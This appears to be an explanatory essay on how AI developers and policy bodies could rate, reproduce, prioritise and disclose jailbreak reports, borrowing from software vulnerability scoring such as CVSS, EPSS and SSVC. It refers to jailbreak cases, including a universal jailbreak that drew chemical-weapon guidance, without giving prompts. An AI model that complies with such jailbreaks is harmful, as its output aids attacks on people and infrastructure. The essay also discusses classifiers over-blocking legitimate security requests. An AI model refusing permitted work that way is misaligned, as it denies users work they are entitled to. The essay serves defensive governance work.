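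The Forum could test fairly cheaply whether raters agree. Raters at each member company and a few outsiders could separately score 30 past jailbreak reports, and the companies could compare the results before anyone discusses them. They would need to compare the individual scores as well as the levels, because two raters can reach the same total for opposite reasons. All the raters should use the same baseline, meaning the same date and list of existing tools, for half of the reports and choose their own for the rest. If agreement on capability gain was much better in the first half, the companies would know that most of the disagreement came from the baseline, and that a shared list of tools would improve the ratings more than a better formula would.

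## Using the rating to decide what to fix first

The November framework does not bind developers, but it may recommend a response for each severity level. Ferreira's description of it as a rating system does not settle whether the Forum suggests deadlines, duties to notify others or rules for rescoring.

In June, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class on its own scale. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The announcement gives no response time for less severe jailbreaks and no deadline for replacing the preliminary measures with a full repair. Anthropic also promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing, but it did not say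 which level counts as significant.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends that the US government also match its response to severity. The options range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, with broader safeguard fixes and user identity checks in between. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their security. CNAS doesn't specify which severity calls for which response, so officials would still have to decide how severe a jailbreak must be before they cut off public access.

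### Receiving, reproducing and scoring a report

A developer can do little with a jailbreak report it can't reproduce. In its general security bounty programme, Anthropic asks for reproducible steps and doesn't pay for reports without them. A jailbreak report needs the full prompt, the model version, the date and the output, because the developer may have changed a classifier since the test. The Fable 5 dispute began without this material, at least by Anthropic's account. According to CNAS, the company described the finding as supported only by "verbal evidence".

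The developer then tries the technique several times, since a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a report is wrong, because the technique could still succeed on up to 26% of attempts, at 95% confidence.

CNAS recommends that the government reproduce variants of each attack and test the attack on other companies' models. Both steps would also be useful to a developer. Variants show whether the weakness lies in one odd wording or in something more general, which affects the choice of fix. Tests on other models show which companies need a warning and provide part of the baseline for capability gain.

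The next step is scoring, which can take days if done carefully. If attackers are already using the technique, the developer should assign a provisional level from the reporter's evidence and temporarily block the technique while the raters finish. This risks a mistaken block, which can be undone the following week, to prevent harm that may be permanent, such as a hospital losing its records.

### Fixes and the safety margin

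A common fix is to train a classifier on examples of the reported technique. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 within the 18 days that the export controls lasted, though with the government watching and the model offline. How long such fixes usually take is disputed. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer may be able to block a technique in days but need months to remove the underlying weakness.

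Anthropic acknowledged that the new Fable 5 classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Widening the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, has the same effect on a larger scale.

Suppose a model receives a million security-related requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. On its normal setting, the classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. On its strict setting, it blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the legitimate ones.

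| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 9,990 |
| Strict | 10 | 49,950 |

The strict setting stops 40 more harmful requests but blocks 39,960 more legitimate ones, or about 1,000 for each harmful request stopped. The ratio is so high because harmful requests are rare. The severity rating helps the developer judge whether this trade-off is acceptable, which depends on what the 40 requests would have achieved. The trade-off is worthwhile if they would have produced new exploits for power stations, but there is almost no benefit if they would have produced only what a free scanner already provides.

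Some of those people are defenders, and if they can't investigate a flaw, it may stay open for an attacker to find. Resilient Cyber's writer ran into this problem while researching an article on jailbreak scoring. When the writer asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, it handed the conversation to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Tech Jack Solutions reports that, in Anthropic's early data, such handovers occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all users and predates the stricter classifier. The rate was probably much higher for security professionals and much lower for people using the model to plan holidays.

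A better classifier can ease the trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model has a wider safety margin than its predecessor, Fable 5, because it is more capable at cyber tasks, yet its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

Another, easier response to some low-severity jailbreaks is to stop blocking the behaviour. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1 and now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. If the Amazon researchers' June requests were of this kind, most of them would no longer need a jailbreak, although getting the exploit code still would.

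Stronger measures affect more people. Identity checks keep out anonymous attackers, but also legitimate users who can't or won't prove who they are. Suspending a model stops every jailbreak and every legitimate use, so it makes sense only when no narrower measure can contain the danger.

### Retesting and rescoring

After installing a fix, the developer has to repeat the original attack, try its variants and run a set of harmless requests to see how many the fix blocks. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on mitigations covers both implementing and assessing safeguards.

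Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, each independently, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 tries. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. A retest should therefore record the quality of these answers as well as their number.

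The developer then rescores whatever remains. It should also keep the original rating, because that rating determines how thoroughly to search old conversations for people who used the jailbreak before the fix. A technique that was Critical for three weeks justifies a thorough search even if it is now harmless.

### Three findings in one queue

In this invented example, a team has three open findings and can work on only one at a time. The exploit method from the earlier scoring example is rated High, but only a trusted researcher and the developer know it. A ransomware prompt is rated Medium, and users of a criminal forum are already running it. A scanning trick is rated Low but is popular.

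| Finding | Severity | Expected harm per week | Time to repair | Weekly cost of the fix to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit method | High | $60,000 | 6 weeks | Negligible |
| Ransomware prompt | Medium | $40,000 | 1 week | Negligible |
| Scanning trick | Low | $1,000 | 1 week | $5,000 |

The expected harm of the exploit method combines a small chance that an attacker finds it with very large damage if one does.

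If the team repairs jailbreaks in order of severity, it starts with the exploit method. That jailbreak stays open for six weeks and the ransomware prompt for seven, for a total expected harm of $640,000 (6 × $60,000 + 7 × $40,000). If the team starts with the ransomware prompt, the total is $460,000 (1 × $40,000 + 7 × $60,000). The Medium finding should go first because it is much quicker to repair, even though the High one does more harm per week.

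For a single team, the order that minimises total harm comes from dividing each finding's weekly harm by its repair time and starting with the largest result:

priority = expected harm per week ÷ weeks to repair

The ransomware prompt gets 40,000 and the exploit method gets 10,000. If a leak raised the exploit method's expected harm above $240,000 a week, the exploit method would become the first one to fix.

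The team should leave the scanning trick alone, since the fix would do five times as much harm to legitimate users as it would prevent. The team could look for a more precise fix later, or permit the scanning.

This rule seems to conflict with the Anthropic draft, which lets raters raise the level of a jailbreak that has no near-term mitigation. In the queue, a long repair time lowers a finding's priority. The two can be reconciled, because a slow repair is a good reason to warn others, watch for the technique and perhaps restrict access in the meantime, but it doesn't justify making a one-week repair wait six weeks.

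Under its policy for disclosing flaws in other organisations' software, Anthropic may allow more time when a patch is unusually complex, and it shortens the timeline when attackers are exploiting the flaw. A jailbreak policy could adopt both provisions.

Developers can't know the weekly harm exactly, but a rough dollar estimate is enough to order this queue. The hardest part to estimate is the chance that someone will use a jailbreak, and software security researchers have worked on this kind of problem for years.

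### Severity and the chance of attack in software security

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs et al., 2023) cites earlier research that found that attackers exploited only 2% to 7% of published software vulnerabilities. AI tools may have changed that share since then, because they help people find more flaws and write more exploits.

CVSS base scores don't predict which flaws attackers will exploit. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that using CVSS severity alone to choose which flaws to fix works no better than choosing at random. If that is right, and attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws, a team that fixes the 200 most severe will fix about ten of those 50.

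The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. Its statistical model uses more than 1,400 features of each flaw, along with security companies' records of real attacks. Resilient Cyber reports that teams using the third version of EPSS could cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy requires. But EPSS doesn't account for what an attack would damage, so it could assign a 90% chance of exploitation to a flaw that affects only an office printer.

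Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree, in which an analyst's answers to a few questions lead to an action. In the version for organisations that produce software, the questions cover whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how useful it is to them, how much control it gives them and whether it threatens public safety. The possible actions are to defer the repair, schedule it, do it ahead of schedule or do it immediately.

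The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has adopted this approach for federal agencies. Its directive BOD 26-04 replaced CVSS-based repair requirements with ones based on SSVC, according to Resilient Cyber. Resilient Cyber also warns that the data needed to answer the tree's questions are still incomplete.

### What could carry over to jailbreaks

A version of SSVC could work for jailbreaks now, because it relies more on judgement than on statistics. A developer could ask whether anyone is using the technique, whether it adds anything to existing tools, whether an unskilled person could use it, and whether a narrow fix exists. The developer would fix the ransomware prompt immediately because people are using it, fix the exploit method early and monitor it closely, and leave the scanning trick for later. The decision tree gives the same order as the arithmetic, but doesn't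 require anyone to assign a value to harm.

There is some precedent for combining a scoring system with SSVC's decision trees. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, reports that the system already incorporates the trees.

EPSS would be much harder to copy. Its model can be trained on thousands of exploited vulnerabilities, each with a public identifier that lets researchers match an attack to a flaw. Jailbreaks have no shared identifiers, and rewording a prompt may or may not make it a new technique. If attackers used 5% of the 50 jailbreaks a developer had recorded, the developer would have two or three positive examples, far too few to train a useful model.

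Every prompt to a hosted model passes through the developer's systems, whereas a company that sells a database program usually can't see attacks on its customers' machines. If the developer's privacy commitments allow, it can search those prompts for a reported technique and count the accounts using it. The search may miss reworded versions, and it doesn't work for models that people download and run themselves.

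Forum members could pool such counts under a common identifier for each technique. A list of jailbreaks seen in real misuse would be a good start. CISA keeps a similar list for software, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, and a jailbreak version would help small developers that see too little traffic to notice an attack early.

### Who grades the reports

All of these methods depend on grades that developers mostly assign to reports about their own products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper object that a company that boasts of withstanding outside tests has a reason to understate a successful attack. People who report jailbreaks often can't check the grade because they never see the rubric. Developers may also disagree about severity, so a finding that one puts in its top class may barely interest another.

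Their objection applies most strongly to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks in this area. A researcher has to be accepted into the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and submit jailbreaks to a grader whose rubric the researcher can't see. Anthropic's NDA covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it agrees to disclosure.

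Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to outside pressure after the export controls rather than to the size of the risk.

Elsewhere a report may get no grade. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Companies may stay silent partly because a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them later.

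There are still good reasons for confidentiality. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the developer can block it, attackers can simply copy it, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept that NDAs help prevent this. Some secrecy makes sense even after a fix, because an attacker might modify the published prompt until it works again or try it on another company's model that hasn't been fixed. A very detailed rubric for biological weapons could also show attackers which information matters most.

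These reasons justify withholding prompts and dangerous outputs, but they don't require permanent silence about a jailbreak's existence. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose NDAs that protect the full prompts and outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The NDAs would also exempt reports to governments and other affected developers. Gleave and Barton-Cooper also ask for year-round reporting channels, regular sharing of jailbreak data between companies, and a public rubric detailed enough for a domain expert to judge whether a finding qualifies as severe.

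With a published rubric, a reporter can predict a grade and point to the criterion a developer misapplied. But the rubric doesn't show which tools the developer chose as a baseline or how its tests went, and it doesn't require anyone to fix anything. Anthropic has published its cyber criteria but still grades the reports itself. Gleave and Barton-Cooper would therefore add an appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. Those statistics would reveal repeated unfair grading, though a single unfair grade might still go unnoticed.

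The lack of outside checks extends beyond jailbreak reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

### Sharing findings and grading them elsewhere

In the longer term, Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish how long the fixes took for each model.

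CERT/CC has coordinated responses to software vulnerabilities in much this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, though it depends on developers choosing to respond. A clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need very good security.

Notifying companies at the same time matters because the same jailbreak often works on models from several companies. The current bounty agreements don't make clear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another. Under the Forum's information-sharing agreement, however, the company that receives the report can pass it on to other members. Gleave and Barton-Cooper ask the companies to publish how much they use this agreement. Each recipient would still have to rescore the jailbreak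 on its own model, where it may unlock more or less.

Proposals differ on who should own the scale. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process that includes assessing severity. Resilient Cyber prefers an established security organisation such as OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If that body took on jailbreak ratings, it could make grades more consistent between the three companies, but they would still be grading themselves.
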